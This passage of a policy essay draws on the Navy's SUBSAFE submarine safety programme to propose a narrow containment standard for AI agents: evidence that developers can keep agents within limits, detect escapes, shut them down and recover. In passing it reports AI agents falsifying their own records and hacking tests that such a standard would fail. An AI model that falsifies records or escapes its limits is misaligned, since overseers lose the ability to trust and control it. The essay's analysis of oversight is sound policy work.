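Sullivan's engineers know how steel and seawater behave, and they can test a joint before trusting it. Dulac and colleagues criticise earlier studies of highly reliable organisations for examining organisations that had almost complete technical knowledge of their work. Lessons from such organisations may not apply to AI models, which even their developers understand poorly. Applied literally to alignment, SUBSAFE's rule of no certificate without evidence would stop the deployment of every frontier model. Some people would welcome that, but it is a different policy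 from the one the Navy adopted.

An overseer could instead copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. The programme requires evidence only that water will stay out of a submarine and that the crew can surface if it doesn't. The AI equivalent would be evidence that a developer can keep agents inside their limits, notice when they get out, shut them down and recover its systems. Engineers can test all of these without understanding a model's motives. OpenAI's hacking tests of July 2026 would have failed such a standard. Until the evidence exists, the overseer could limit what agents may do unsupervised, as the Navy does with its depth restriction.

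The evidence would need outside checks, because AI agents have already falsified their own records, much as the metallurgist did. Standards would also need to change faster. The Navy revised its criteria 37 times in 11 years, when a submarine took about five years to build, but AI companies release new models every few months.

A containment programme like this wouldn't stop the lending model from discriminating, because the model does so while staying within its limits. For domestic harms, the Navy's method would work best on systems that the government buys, because it can refuse delivery. Police forces could, for example, refuse a face-matching algorithm until its supplier documented acceptable error rates for every ethnic group. But police officers aren't the ones jailed because of a false match, so they have much less reason than a submarine crew to insist on the documentation.
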